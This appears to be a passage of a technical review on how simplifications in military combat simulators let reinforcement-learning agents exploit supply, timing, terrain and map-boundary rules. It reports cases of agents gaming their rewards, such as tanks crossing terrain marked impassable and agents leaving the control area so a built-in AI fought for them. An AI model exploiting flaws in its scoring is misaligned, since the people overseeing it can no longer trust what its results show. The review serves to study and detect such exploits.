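Ballard's experiment comparing combat rules also tested what happens to a trained red team when its opponent changes. In the final battles of each run, every blue unit made a random move with a probability of either 25 or 75 percent and otherwise followed the fixed policy that red had trained against.

Red won 32 percent of these battles on average, with averages of 22, 30 and 41 percent for the three learning algorithms. Most agents won either almost none of their battles or almost all of them, so few were near the average. Ballard concludes that red was "fairly resistant" to changes in blue's strategy.

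The evidence for this is thin, mainly because Ballard reports no win rate from before the change. For the second stage, in which red trained against the unaltered blue team, Ballard recorded only how long training took. A fall to 32 percent would support the conclusion if red had been winning 35 percent of its battles, but contradict it if red had been winning 90 percent. Many of the red teams that won none of their final battles may never have learned to beat the original blue team either.

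Ballard could compare only the two amounts of random movement, and the difference between them had no significant effect across all runs (p = 0.64). Random moves should hurt red by breaking any pattern it has memorised, but they should also help red by making blue fight worse, so the two effects could cancel out. A blue team with a different, competent plan would be a harder test, but the experiment did not include one.

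The one sign of sensitivity to random movement is also doubtful. In Ballard's statistical model, random movement has a large negative coefficient (−0.73) for agents trained with proximal policy optimization. If the two settings are coded as −1 and +1, as the model's other coefficients suggest, going from 25 to 75 percent random moves would lower the win rate by 146 percentage points, which is impossible. The plain correlation for the same agents is close to zero (0.04). The model fits dozens of terms to only 92 runs, so the coefficient is probably an artefact.

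A better test would run each frozen red team for 100 battles against the original blue team, then for another 100 against several blue teams trained separately. The drop in red's success between the two sets would measure how much of that success was specific to the original blue team.

### Opponents that learn

Self-play replaces the scripted opponent with a second learning agent, usually a copy of the first. When one side finds a trick, the other gains by learning to counter it, so a plan that relies on a single trigger tends to stop working.

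*Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments Through Neural Network-Informed Search* (Ganger and Leal, 2022) describes work at General Dynamics, a defence contractor, that applied AlphaZero to a small electronic-warfare game. Each side tries to send more intelligence reports to its own receiver than the other side does. Units move on a grid, transmit or receive on one of three radio bands, and can jam the enemy. AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed for chess and go, searches ahead through possible moves, guided by a neural network that learns from the results of its own games. The only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

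Ganger and Leal trained three agents separately, each over 50,000 games, and tested them against a scripted opponent that none of them had trained against. The script moved an aircraft into view of the receiver and transmitted. The agents lost to it badly early in training and beat it almost every time by the end. The script could deliver at most two reports because it never used the aircraft to relay the five held at headquarters, which the agents learned to do.

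The team also played the agents against one another, with ten games for each pairing and choice of sides. Every set ended 10–0. When the two best agents met, whichever played Red won all ten games. Red starts with half a point to prevent draws. The simulator has no random events, so these uniform results suggest that each set was close to one game repeated ten times. If so, each set is much weaker evidence of the agents' relative strength than ten independent games would be.

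In a simpler version of the game, the agents learned what Ganger and Leal call a "bait-and-switch". One unit transmits on band 1 while its partner listens on band 2, so nothing gets through. The opponent can jam only one band per step. The unit on the jammed band then moves to its partner's band, and one report gets through before the jammer can follow.

This strategy is clever, but it depends on the rule that the jammer cannot cover both bands at once. A jammer that could would block both switches. Real jammers can spread their power over several bands, though with less power in each. The strategy also requires each side to see the other's settings, which the game allows because both have complete information. Ganger and Leal present the behaviour as a sign of intelligence. They did not rerun the agents with a stronger jammer, so nobody has measured how much the observed strategy depends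 on the fidelity gap.

Self-play gives little protection against this kind of exploit, because both sides train in the same simulator. An agent can learn to counter an opponent's habits, but it can't learn to jam two bands if the simulator has no such action. Both sides then learn strategies that depend on the omission, and their win rates against each other stay near 50 percent, so the flaw doesn't show up in the score.

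A larger pool of opponents has the same limit. Falco's training league should have removed any tactic that worked against only one style of flying, but the head-on attack survived because every member of the league fought with the same simulated gun. Its survival against varied opponents is evidence that it did not depend on one enemy's habits, but not evidence of how well it would work with real shells.

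## Unlimited or instant resupply

Designers can easily leave out ammunition, fuel, repairs and transport, because a short simulated battle runs well without them. Self-play can't correct a simulator's supply rules, because both sides share them.

### Four ways to supply a unit

The most severe simplification is unlimited supplies. The gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials never ran out of ammunition. In B-ACE, an open-source environment for training agents in air combat beyond visual range, aircraft burn no fuel and always fly at maximum thrust. Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro (2024), in *B-ACE*, call this reasonable for specific combat conditions. It is reasonable for a fight of a few minutes, but by default a battle can last 30 minutes. An aircraft at the top speed of 650 knots can cover 325 nautical miles in that time without having to keep fuel for the flight home.

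A milder simplification gives each unit a fixed load and refills it instantly. The Institute for Defense Analyses did roughly this in OPTSA, a 1970s model that searches for the best way to divide aircraft among missions. Each aircraft can fly only a limited number of sorties (single-aircraft flights) a day. But *Revised OPTSA Model* (Anderson, Bracken and Schwartz, 1975) lists among the model's limitations that aircraft carry the same notional load of munitions throughout the war. The air bases never run short of the best bombs. A shelter that is hit but not destroyed is repaired and usable again the next day.

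Other models limit the total supply but do not require roads, trucks or ports to deliver it. OPTSA treats reinforcements this way. The analyst enters how many divisions and aircraft arrive each day, and they join the battle that day.

Full supply modelling tracks both the goods and the route they travel. In War in the East 2, a commercial wargame about the Eastern Front of the Second World War, units use general supplies, ammunition and fuel. They must be within range of a depot to receive them, according to the rules chapter *Logistics*. Command, a commercial simulator of air and naval warfare, models aircraft turnaround in detail. *Aircraft sortie rates*, a guide by its developer, WarfareSims, covers how long it takes to ready an aircraft and distinguishes a short surge of flights from a pace that a squadron can sustain.

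Some 1970s military models also went further than OPTSA. *An Examination and Evaluation of the Concepts of the Tactical Air War* (Leger, 1979) reviews several of them. The Lulejian model had a submodel for logistics and attacks on supply lines. In another model, TAWAG, an attack on an air base could damage its runways and ground-support organisation, which then recovered at set rates.

Wargamers complain that logistics gets too little attention. Rocky Mountain Navy's *LOG-ing in #Wargames* (2019), a hobbyist's blog post, describes a conference seminar where logistics was called the "Red Headed Stepchild of Wargaming". The blogger had hoped to learn how to put logistics into a game but mostly heard reasons for doing so. One seminar is weak evidence about the profession. The limitations that Anderson and colleagues list are stronger evidence, but only about one model.

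### One launcher over four hours

These choices affect how many missiles a launcher can fire. A launcher that fires once a minute, holds 8 missiles and takes an hour to reload can fire 32 in a four-hour battle, in minutes 1 to 8, 69 to 76, 137 to 144 and 205 to 212.

| Supply rule | Shots in four hours |
|---|---|
| Unlimited missiles | 240 |
| 8 missiles, refilled instantly | 240 |
| A stock of 100 missiles that needs no transport | 100 |
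| 8 missiles, an hour to reload | 32 |
| 8 missiles, and the enemy cuts the road before the first reload | 8 |

If a simulator limits the load to eight missiles but refills it instantly, the limit changes only the display.

The best firing plan depends on how many missiles are available. Suppose one target appears each minute for four hours and every shot hits. Every tenth target is an enemy launcher worth 10 points, and the rest are trucks worth 1 point each. With unlimited missiles, firing at everything scores 24 × 10 + 216 × 1 = 456 points, while firing only at launchers scores 240. With the hour-long reload, firing at everything destroys 3 launchers and 29 trucks, for 59 points, while firing only at launchers uses 16 missiles and scores 160. Training with unlimited missiles therefore doesn't reward an agent for waiting for launchers, which is the better plan when reloading takes an hour.

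Instant resupply rewards a bad tactic in the defender and also keeps the attacker from learning a good one. Eight cheap drones can draw a launcher's eight missiles, giving aircraft an hour to pass while it reloads. If the simulator refills the launcher instantly, drones sent a minute apart achieve nothing, so an attacking agent won't learn to use them.

### Fuel and the road behind

Unlimited fuel rewards deep advances, because a column that drives 300 km into enemy territory fights as well there as it did at the start. A stock without transport has almost the same effect until the total runs out. With trucks, what arrives depends on the distance. If n trucks each carry c tonnes and drive L km a day, and the depot is d km behind the front, then

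tonnes delivered per day = n × c × L / (2d)

because every load needs a trip out and a trip back. Sixty trucks that carry 10 tonnes each and drive 300 km a day deliver 1,800 tonnes a day at 50 km, 900 at 100 km and 300 at 300 km. (This leaves out loading time and the fuel that the trucks burn, so the real figures would be lower.) A force that uses 900 tonnes a day can therefore advance 100 km and must then pause while someone builds a new depot further forward. If the enemy destroys half of the trucks, the limit falls to 50 km. Guards along the road now contribute to the score, and so do raids on the enemy's road.

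Human players quickly learn to protect their supplies when the rules require it. In *Unity of Command*, a column about the computer wargame of that name, James describes sending most of his troops down a long railway and leaving a few to guard his supplies. The computer's units broke through behind him, and he turned back to close the gap but ran out of time for a decisive victory.

Constant fire and unsupported advances by learning agents are exploits inferred from unlimited resupply. B-ACE illustrates why they are hard to observe. In one of its trials, two agents defended a position against two aircraft that flew straight on and never reacted. The agents learned to split up and attack as soon as possible. Unlimited fuel could explain this, but the tactic is also sensible against an enemy that does not shoot back. Rerunning the frozen agents with a fuel limit would separate the two explanations.

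The same trial suggests that the agents did not waste missiles, although they could carry up to six each. B-ACE's default reward subtracts 0.1 for each missile fired and another 0.5 if it misses, and it adds 3 for a hit. If p is the chance of a hit, a shot is worth

3p − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.1 = 3.5p − 0.6

which is positive when p is above about 17 percent. (A hit can also help to complete the mission, for which the agents receive 10 points, so the real threshold may be lower.) The trained agents' average reward came close to 16, the total for two hits and a completed mission. Since every miss costs 0.6, they can't have missed often, unless small bonuses for tasks such as tracking the enemy made up the difference. A price on each shot thus seems to have taught some economy without any supply system. It does not rise as the magazine empties, however, and it has no connection with roads or reloading.

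### Spending everything before the clock stops

Even a simulation with realistic supplies has another fidelity gap, the end-of-clock effect, because it has to stop at some point. If the score counts only what happened before the end, leftover missiles, fuel and aircraft add nothing to it. An optimizer therefore gains by using them up in the last period, however little each one achieves.

Take a 30-day air war in which each aircraft flies one sortie a day. A sortie in support of the ground troops earns 1 point, and an enemy support sortie costs 1 point. A sortie against an enemy airfield earns nothing directly but destroys 0.1 aircraft on average, and each of those would have flown a support sortie on every remaining day. On day t, an airfield sortie is therefore worth

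0.1 × (30 − t)

This is more than 1 before day 20 and less than 1 after it. The best plan is to attack airfields for the first 19 days and send everything to the ground troops for the last 10. Either choice is equally good on day 20. If the analyst runs the same war for 60 days, the switch moves to day 50, so the best use of the aircraft on day 25 depends on the run length the analyst chose.

Mathematicians found this pattern long before learning agents existed. *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959), written for RAND, solves a war game in which attacking the enemy's air force and defending against its attacks affect later strikes, but only ground support contributes to the payoff. The later *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War* treats bombers and fighters separately, and its best plan puts all resources into ground support for the last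 strikes of the campaign. Leger reports a similar result from Fulkerson and Johnson, in which aircraft attack air bases up to a certain period and support ground troops from then on.

These proofs concern the best plan, so the end-of-clock effect is still a derived exploit for learning agents. It is unusually secure, because a good enough optimizer must arrive at the late switch on such a model. The switch would be correct if the war were certain to end on day 30, for example because both sides had agreed to a ceasefire. It is an exploit when day 30 is only where the analyst chose to end the model run.

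OPTSA was vulnerable to the same effect. *Two Models for Optimal Allocation of Aircraft Sorties* presented the original version in 1975 as a game between two sides with three possible scores. One was the position of the front line, and the other two were running totals of firepower, one including ground forces and one excluding them. None gave value to aircraft that survived the war. The analyst usually used the score from the last day.

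OPTSA's coarse timing could make the effect larger. The model allowed at most three decision periods, and each side had to keep the same division of aircraft throughout a period. The cases that Anderson and colleagues timed included a 30-day war with periods of 10 and 20 days. In the example above, an airfield sortie during the last 20 days would prevent an average of 0.95 enemy sorties, slightly less than the 1 point for ground support. An optimizer limited to one choice per period would therefore neglect the airfields for 20 days instead of 10.

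Planning one period at a time is even worse, because the planner treats every period as the last. In *A Nonlinear Programing Model for Optimized Sortie Allocation*, Wirths calls the existing practice of assigning sorties this way "myopic" and proposes optimizing all the periods together. The plan then accounts for later periods, but still ignores what happens after the campaign ends.

An analyst can diagnose an end-of-clock effect by moving the end date and checking whether the plan shifts. A lopsided plan is not enough evidence, since other simplifications produce lopsided plans too. *Sortie Optimization* (1994) describes a simple linear program for US Air Force planning that assigns each type of aircraft entirely to one type of target, and might even send every aircraft to the same type of target. These extreme assignments result from adding up target values in proportion to the number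 of sorties.

Unlimited replacements distort the same decision from the first day. Anderson and colleagues point out that if a commander could replace every lost aircraft one for one, but could not otherwise add any, the best plan would probably be to send all aircraft to support the ground troops all the time. If both sides can replace their losses this way, bombing an airfield gives no lasting advantage. Many OPTSA runs soon left at least one side severely short of aircraft, and unlimited replacements would have removed the shortage that made the decision hard.

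### Giving leftovers a value

The usual fix is to count the value of whatever is left at the end toward the final score. According to Leger, the US Air Force's TAC CONTENDER model summed the daily differences in bomb tonnage delivered, then added a "potential value" for the day after the war ended. The revised OPTSA offered a score based on surviving aircraft, with weights set by the analyst for each type on each side. It also offered a broader score that combined survivors with firepower delivered and subtracted points if too few aircraft remained for quick-reaction alert.

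In the 30-day example, suppose that the agent loses w points for each enemy aircraft that survives to the end. An airfield sortie on day t is then worth 0.1 × (30 − t + w). The switch disappears when w is above 10, but a smaller weight only delays it. With w = 5, for example, it moves from day 20 to day 25.

If the score gives too much weight to leftover missiles, the agent hoards them. Firing a missile with a 30 percent chance of destroying a 10-point target earns 3 points on average. If each leftover missile earns 4 points, the agent won't fire. The correct weight is the value the missile would have in the next battle, which a simulator that models only one battle can't calculate. Anderson and colleagues note that OPTSA's best strategies can differ widely from one score to another, so the analyst's guess about the value of leftover missiles can determine the plan.

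They also describe a repair that needs no weights for survivors, which is to make the length of the war uncertain. If V(t) is the value of a unit of firepower on day t and P(t) is the chance that the war lasts at least that long, the model should count

P(t) × V(t)

OPTSA could not do this. Someone would have to guess P(t), but a fixed 30-day war is also a guess, with P(t) equal to 1 up to day 30 and 0 afterwards. Suppose instead that the war has a 1 in 30 chance of ending after each day. It still lasts 30 days on average, but on any day that the war is still going, the expected number of further days is 29. An airfield sortie is then always worth 0.1 × 29 = 2.9 points, and the late switch disappears. (The value would fall as the enemy ran out of aircraft to destroy, at which point supporting the ground troops would be right for a better reason.)

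Reinforcement learning normally uses a similar weighting, called discounting, which can distort an agent's choice of when to fire and when to hold fire. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024), which presents a training environment for long-range air combat, calls this choice one of the crucial decisions in air combat. It also gives the standard discounting formula, in which a reward t decisions later counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ is a number such as 0.99. B-ACE's agents make one decision a second, so with γ = 0.99 a reward five minutes away counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An agent with one missile left would fire it at a 1-point truck now, because a 10-point launcher in five minutes would be worth only half a point. An hour-long reload would have practically no influence on its choice. The designer can raise γ or have the agent decide less often. With one decision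 a minute and γ still at 0.99, the launcher keeps 95 percent of its value.

A simulator can easily count missiles, but its ammunition limits are realistic only if units also fire at a realistic rate. Cady (2018), in *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition*, tested this with JCATS, a simulator that the US Defense Department uses. He ran it with its usual inputs and with inputs measured in the US Army's training battles, including rates of fire, chances of hitting and the speed and spacing of units. Across 300 runs, the source of the data had a highly significant effect on the volume of fire in every variation of the scenario. A simulated tank company could therefore start with the right number of shells and still run out at the wrong time, and an agent would learn to time its attacks and pauses to fit that error.

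## Simplified terrain and movement

Terrain rules limit where a unit can go, how fast it can move and what it can see. Programmers usually store the data for these rules in separate layers, each a set of numbers for the same map cells, and an agent can exploit inconsistencies between layers.

### The layers of a map

The movement layer records how many movement points each cell requires or marks it impassable, and other layers record its height and cover. The terrain in a training simulator can be very simple. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives each kind of terrain only an attack modifier, a defence modifier and a movement cost. The wargame in *Method for making multi-attribute decisions in wargames* (2021) is slightly more detailed, with an elevation for every hexagon, main roads where tanks drive faster and urban areas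 where they can hide.

To test whether one unit can see another, a program typically draws a straight line between them and checks whether the ground or an obstacle rises above it. The test doesn't use movement cost, and often it shouldn't, since infantry can walk through a wood that blocks their view and see across a lake they can't cross.

Exploits can arise when a designer fills in one terrain layer and forgets another. For example, if a building blocks sight but has the movement cost of an open street, a tank can drive into solid masonry, wait where no enemy can see it, and come out to fire. This is a derived exploit, and looking at the map may not reveal it, because the image on the screen can be a separate layer. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) describes a small arena whose boundary walls were at first invisible. Making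 them visible did not affect the agents, because separate shapes called colliders block movement.

A barrier can also let units through when every cell is correct. If units on a square grid can move diagonally, and a ditch is drawn as a diagonal line of impassable cells, a tank can cross the ditch by moving between two of those cells where they touch at the corners. Hexagonal grids avoid this problem because any two cells that touch share a whole side.

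### The TigerClaw experiment

In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues on a US Army Research Laboratory team describe a terrain exploit they found while testing whether reinforcement learning could help commanders plan battles. They could not find a simulator with every feature they needed, so they adapted StarCraft II.

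*First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) explains how the team built TigerClaw, a scenario that came from military experts at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Benning. A Blue task force has to cross a dry riverbed, the Thar Thar Wadi, destroy a Red force and seize an objective on the far side. The team used the largest map the game allows, 256 by 256 tiles, and shaped the ground to "loosely approximate" the real area. The key feature was the wadi, which units could cross at only a few points. The game's siege tanks stood in for American armour and its Banshee aircraft for army aviation. The team took weapon ranges from public sources and speeds from the scenario's orders, but estimated damage and health, aiming for a balanced fight.

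The agent earned 10 points when a Blue unit crossed the wadi and lost 10 when one retreated across it. It also gained 10 for each Red unit destroyed and lost 10 for each Blue one. Without the penalty for retreating, a unit could collect points by driving back and forth. To score crossings, the team marked regions on the map and wrote triggers, which are small rules that run when something happens. When a unit entered a region, the trigger checked that it was Blue, but not how it got there, and added the points.

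The team trained the agent on 8,000 battles against the game's built-in scripted opponent, with twenty copies of the agent gathering experience in parallel. They then tested it in 100 battles and compared it with an agent that acted at random and with a human player who fought 10 battles. The trained agent scored slightly higher than the human and lost fewer units.

Ten battles played by one person are weak evidence of how the agent compares with people. The controls may also have favoured the agent, because the team had changed the Blue units so that they would not even defend themselves without an order. A program can give such orders without tiring or losing track of a unit.

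The amount of training is also unclear. Goecks and colleagues say they could simulate 12,800 battles, or 8 million steps, in a day. At 625 steps per battle, 8,000 battles would come to 5 million steps, but they also say their agents needed more than 40 million steps to achieve satisfactory results. Perhaps each of the twenty copies ran 8,000 battles, or perhaps the reported agent had not finished learning.

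### Armour across the wadi

In their early experiments, the team found that an agent had exploited "a simulator deficiency allowing armored assets to cross impassable terrain". The paper describes the exploit only in that sentence and does not identify the simulator. It could plausibly have been StarCraft II or OpSim, a military simulator in which the team had also built TigerClaw. In StarCraft II, a player picks a destination and the game finds the route, so armour could have crossed the wadi if the movement layer left part of it open. In OpSim, the agent steered with commands such as "move forward" and "move left", so it could have driven into ground that a route-finder would avoid.

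This is an observed exploit that needs no rerun to confirm, because the route no longer exists once the program enforces the barrier. The size of the advantage is unknown. It is unclear whether the team repaired the fault before the comparison with the human player, although the word "early" suggests they did.

Goecks and colleagues say that researchers often miss such exploits during training and find them only by carefully inspecting the trained policy's behavior. The scoring partly explains this, because a tank earns the same 10 points whichever way it crosses. Counting crossings might not reveal the exploits either, because Blue's aircraft could fly over the wadi anywhere.

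The team considers visualization tools essential for finding unintended behaviour and wants better ones. A program could also record every cell that each ground unit enters and compare them with an independent map of impassable ground. A check against the simulator's own movement layer would miss any mistakes in that layer. The team also sees a benefit in these exploits, since a learning agent can expose faults that designers can repair.

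### What one wrong cell is worth

A hypothetical battle with TigerClaw's scoring shows how small the fault can be. Four Blue platoons face a wadi, and two Red platoons hold the only crossing. If Blue attacks the crossing, it loses one platoon (−10), destroys both defenders (+20) and gets three platoons across (+30), for a total of 40 points. If it advances straight ahead, it halts at the bank under fire and loses two platoons, for −20 points.

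Now suppose the simulator lets units move through one cell of the wadi, far from the crossing, as easily as through open desert. All four platoons cross there without a fight and destroy the defenders from behind, scoring 40 + 20 = 60 points.

| Plan | Wadi drawn correctly | One wadi cell wrongly open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the defended crossing | 40 | 40 |
| Advance straight ahead | −20 | 60 |

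On a map the size of TigerClaw's, that is one wrong cell in 65,536. If the wadi is one cell wide and 250 cells long, and each cell has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly open, the chance of at least one gap is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. A few nearly random moves early in training may take a unit through the gap, so the agent doesn't have to search for it deliberately.

The opposite mistake, wrongly closing a real crossing, does less harm to an attacker. The agent plans without the crossing, so its plan may be worse than necessary but could still work on the real ground. A defending agent, however, would learn to leave that crossing unguarded.

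Agents can also misread ground that the simulator represents correctly. The agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), which plays the online strategy game Generals.io, sometimes got stuck in dead ends among mountains. Its developers suspect that its neural network could not calculate distances and so treated blocked ground as passable. The mistake only hurt the agent, so it was not an exploit.

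The TigerClaw agent's view of the map may have carried a similar risk. The agent received its overview as images of 64 by 64 pixels. If an image covered the whole map, each pixel represented 16 tiles, and a crossing one tile wide could easily have disappeared. *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (2022), a later paper on the scenario, used a single image of 256 by 256 pixels.

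### Where the map ends

A simulated battlefield usually stops at a line that nothing can cross, whereas a real one continues beyond the area a commander is watching. On a square grid, enemies can occupy all eight cells around a unit in the open, but only five around a unit at the edge and three around one in a corner. An agent can therefore protect its flank by staying against the edge, a derived exploit that works because no enemy can arrive from beyond it.

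Trained agents have found other exploits at map limits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects several from the researchers involved. In the first experiments with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles for learning agents, the score rose and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and did the fighting. The team changed the boundary rules so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

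In another case, agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator that at first had no boundary. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards endlessly, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going outside. The hiders later learned to force ramps through the new walls by pushing them into a corner at an angle, so that the seekers could not use the ramps. Neither case involves military tactics, but both show agents using a map's limits in ways its designers had not foreseen.

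Designers of combat simulators often penalize leaving the map. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an aircraft loses 5 points for flying out of bounds but only 2 for being shot down. The designers wanted an agent's score to be negative if it left the map, even after destroying two opponents. But a penalty for leaving doesn't discourage agents from flying along the edge.

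*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and gives the fleeing aircraft a penalty that grows exponentially as it nears the boundary. This discourages it from staying near the edge, but the pursuer can then trap it against a line that does not exist in the real sky, and may learn to herd it there instead of catching it in the open. A larger map would weaken both effects because fewer fights would reach the edge, but it would slow training because it takes longer to cross.

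### One-way sight, full speed and crowded cells

A shortcut in the line-of-sight test can let one unit see another without being seen. Suppose two tanks stand 1,000 metres apart on flat ground, with a mound 1.5 metres high 200 metres in front of tank A. The program draws a line from the observer's eye, 2.5 metres up, to the ground under the target. From A, the line is 2 metres high at the mound, so A sees B. From B, the line is only 0.5 metres high there, so B can't see A. If the program used a height of 2.5 metres at both ends, each tank would see the other.

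An agent that finds a position where it can see enemies without being seen can fire at them without being fired on, which is a derived exploit. One-way sight is sometimes realistic, since a soldier at the edge of a wood can see out more easily than an enemy can see in, so the designer can't simply make all sight mutual.

Another derived exploit is driving at full speed through towns or mud. Suppose a road to the objective is 30 km long and a direct route through mud is 15 km. If a vehicle drives at 30 km/h everywhere, the road takes an hour and the mud takes half an hour. If mud slows the vehicle to 5 km/h, the direct route takes three hours. When a simulator uses a single speed for all terrain, roads don't make travel faster, so an agent has no reason to seize or defend a road junction.

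Kelly, Pevey and Roach, in *Reinforcement learning for autonomous and novel behavior in OneSAF*, show how hard such behaviour is to interpret. Their agent trained in OneSAF, a detailed US Army simulator, to kill an enemy and occupy a town. It avoided the road in one scenario and moved along a tree line behind buildings in another, which they describe as hiding. Hiding is a sensible tactic, but avoiding the road would also help the agent if the simulator penalised off-road driving too little. In a third example, the agent found a high point and fired from far away, and they suggest it may have taken advantage of the enemy's accuracy at long range. They do not report rerunning the scenarios with different movement penalties or accuracy, so none of this behaviour is established as an exploit.

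Stacking, or placing several units in one cell, can let an agent concentrate its forces without a crowding penalty. On a hexagonal map with one unit per cell, at most six units can stand next to an enemy and attack it. With ten per cell, sixty can, which multiplies their strength by a hundred under Lanchester's square law. An agent that masses everything in one cell would be using a derived exploit. The simulator in *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* limits each stack, which reduces the advantage, but the limit still has to match the size of the cell.

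### Why finer maps help only partly

A coarse map can omit an obstacle. *Terrain Cover*, a hobby developer's notes on a battle simulation, describes a map that records the dominant type of surface in each cell. If the cells are 100 metres wide, a wadi 20 metres wide is never dominant, so the map leaves it out and tanks drive straight across. Cells 10 metres wide would preserve it.

Finer cells also let an agent learn more precise routes. In Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried both scales while training an infantry unit to cross a maze of buildings and fences. The full version ran in the JCATS simulator, on continuous ground 2,100 units across. The team also built a stand-in on a 20 by 20 grid, with cells 105 units across and barriers in roughly the same places. A 30-unit gap between two buildings would either vanish from such a grid or become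 105 units wide.

The stand-in produced data 300 times faster, and the team used it to choose the rewards and observations before training in JCATS. After an hour of training in JCATS, the agent moved in generally the right direction. After ten days and 136 million steps, it also made fine adjustments around particular obstructions. It observed only its own position, so it must have memorised where those obstructions were, and an agent that memorises a map's walls also learns any gaps left in them by mistake.

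Smaller cells introduce their own errors, because a program that checks positions only at the end of each time step can miss a barrier that a unit crosses mid-step. A tank that covers 100 metres per step always lands in the next 100-metre cell, so the program detects the tank there if that cell is impassable. With 10-metre cells, the program detects a tank crossing a 20-metre wadi only about one time in five.

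A finer map also has more cells that can be wrong. If the designer draws the earlier wadi as a line one cell wide on a grid four times as fine, it has 1,000 cells instead of 250, and the chance of at least one gap rises from 22 to 63 percent. Drawing it four cells wide would make accidental gaps much rarer, because several neighbouring cells would have to be wrong. A finer map can also have gaps that are too narrow for real units. If the simulator stores a company of tanks as a single point, the company can pass through an opening one metre wide, which a coarse map would have closed.

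Finer grid cells can't add information that the survey never recorded. If surveyors measured heights every 100 metres and the program fills in smooth slopes between them, the map contains none of the small rises that hide a tank on real ground. An agent trained on this map would see and fire further than it could in reality.

Another approach replaces cells with a network of linked points. *Abstracting Geo-specific Terrains to Scale Up Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers part of a village at the US Army's National Training Center with 1,812 waypoints that guide the agents' movement. A link drawn through a wall would let agents pass through it, as a wrong cell can, but a program can check a few thousand links against the original terrain fairly easily.

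A fault in a shared map can carry over into later studies that use the map. *COA-GPT* (2024) used the TigerClaw scenario to test battle plans written by language models. Descriptions of that scenario disagree on how many crossings the wadi has. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) counts two viable crossing points, while *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts four. The map may have changed between studies, but a defender with the same force would need a different plan for two crossings than for four.

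Goecks and colleagues recommend training on varied terrain. This should stop an agent from relying on an error in one map cell, because the next map won't have it. Varied terrain doesn't help with a faulty rule that applies on every map, such as a single speed for roads and mud.

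## Units that never break

Even on accurate terrain, simulated troops can do things that real troops would not. In a simple simulator, a company that has lost 90% of its soldiers still moves, fires and obeys, because the program removes the dead without changing how the survivors behave. Real soldiers under fire take cover and shoot less even when nothing hits them, an effect called suppression. They also tire, and some panic or refuse an order that would probably kill them. Few battles end with one side wiped out. Helmbold (1971) observes in *Decision in Battle* that a weakening force will usually withdraw, or surrender if it can't.

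A unit's breakpoint is the level of loss at which it stops fighting, withdraws or surrenders. A simulator without breakpoints in effect sets every unit's breakpoint at 100 percent.

### How a breakpoint reverses the result

Suppose 100 Blue soldiers fight 80 Red soldiers with equal weapons under Lanchester's square law. The difference between the squares of their numbers, 100² − 80² = 3,600, stays the same throughout the battle.

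If Blue withdraws after losing 20 percent of its force, it leaves with 80 soldiers. Red then has √(80² − 3,600) ≈ 53 left and holds the field. Red has lost a third of its force, a larger share than Blue, and wins only because it kept fighting. If Red also withdraws at 20 percent, it leaves with 64 soldiers, and Blue still has √(64² + 3,600) ≈ 88.

| Blue withdraws at | Red withdraws at | Result |
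|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Blue wins with 60 left |
| 20% losses | Never | Red wins with 53 left |
| 20% losses | 20% losses | Blue wins with 88 left |

More generally, to drive off A soldiers who withdraw after losing a fraction b, an enemy that never withdraws needs more than

A × √(1 − (1 − b)²)

soldiers. For 100 soldiers and a breakpoint of 20 percent this comes to 60, so 61 soldiers who never break would win. With a breakpoint of 10 percent, 44 would be enough.

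A designer can accidentally create this mismatch by giving a scripted enemy a withdrawal rule while letting the agent's units fight for as long as the agent orders. If neither side has a breakpoint, the right side still wins in this example, but it loses 40 soldiers instead of 12.

### When real units stop fighting

The 20 percent figure is only an illustration, and the historical evidence is against using any single number. Helmbold, writing for RAND, tested a method that many simulators used, in which each side draws a random breakpoint before the battle and the side that reaches its breakpoint first loses. The breakpoints are drawn from a break curve, which gives the probability that a force will have quit by each level of loss. A fixed threshold is the special case in which the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at one value. Helmbold names RAND, the Research Analysis Corporation and the Center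 for Naval Analyses as users of fixed thresholds.

The test needed two further assumptions. One was that the same break curves apply to every battle. The other was that the two sides' losses rise together in a fixed relation,

attacker's fraction lost = φ(defender's fraction lost)

where φ is a single increasing function. If so, φ should come out the same whoever wins. Helmbold estimated it from the distributions of losses in 1,080 battles, once using the attackers' victories and once using the defenders'. When the attacker won, the defender's fractional losses were roughly twice the attacker's. When the defender won, the attacker's were roughly twice the defender's. No single φ can produce both results, and Helmbold concluded that combat models relying on breakpoints were suspect.

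This refutes the three assumptions taken together, but not necessarily the idea of a breakpoint. If every force had quit at exactly 10 percent losses, but skill and luck had made the ratio of losses different in each battle, every loser would have lost 10 percent and every winner less. Losers could still have had about twice the winners' losses. Helmbold also notes that the historical figures may include soldiers killed in the rout after their side broke, which would raise the losers' percentage.

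A fixed threshold is hard to defend, because losing forces did not all stop at about the same level of loss. Helmbold lists 13 battles in which the defender lost at least 60 percent of its force, including 63 percent at the Monongahela, 97 percent at the Alamo and 100 percent at Iwo Jima. He also quotes an earlier study by Dorothy Clark, who called a specific casualty percentage "a gross oversimplification not supported by combat data".

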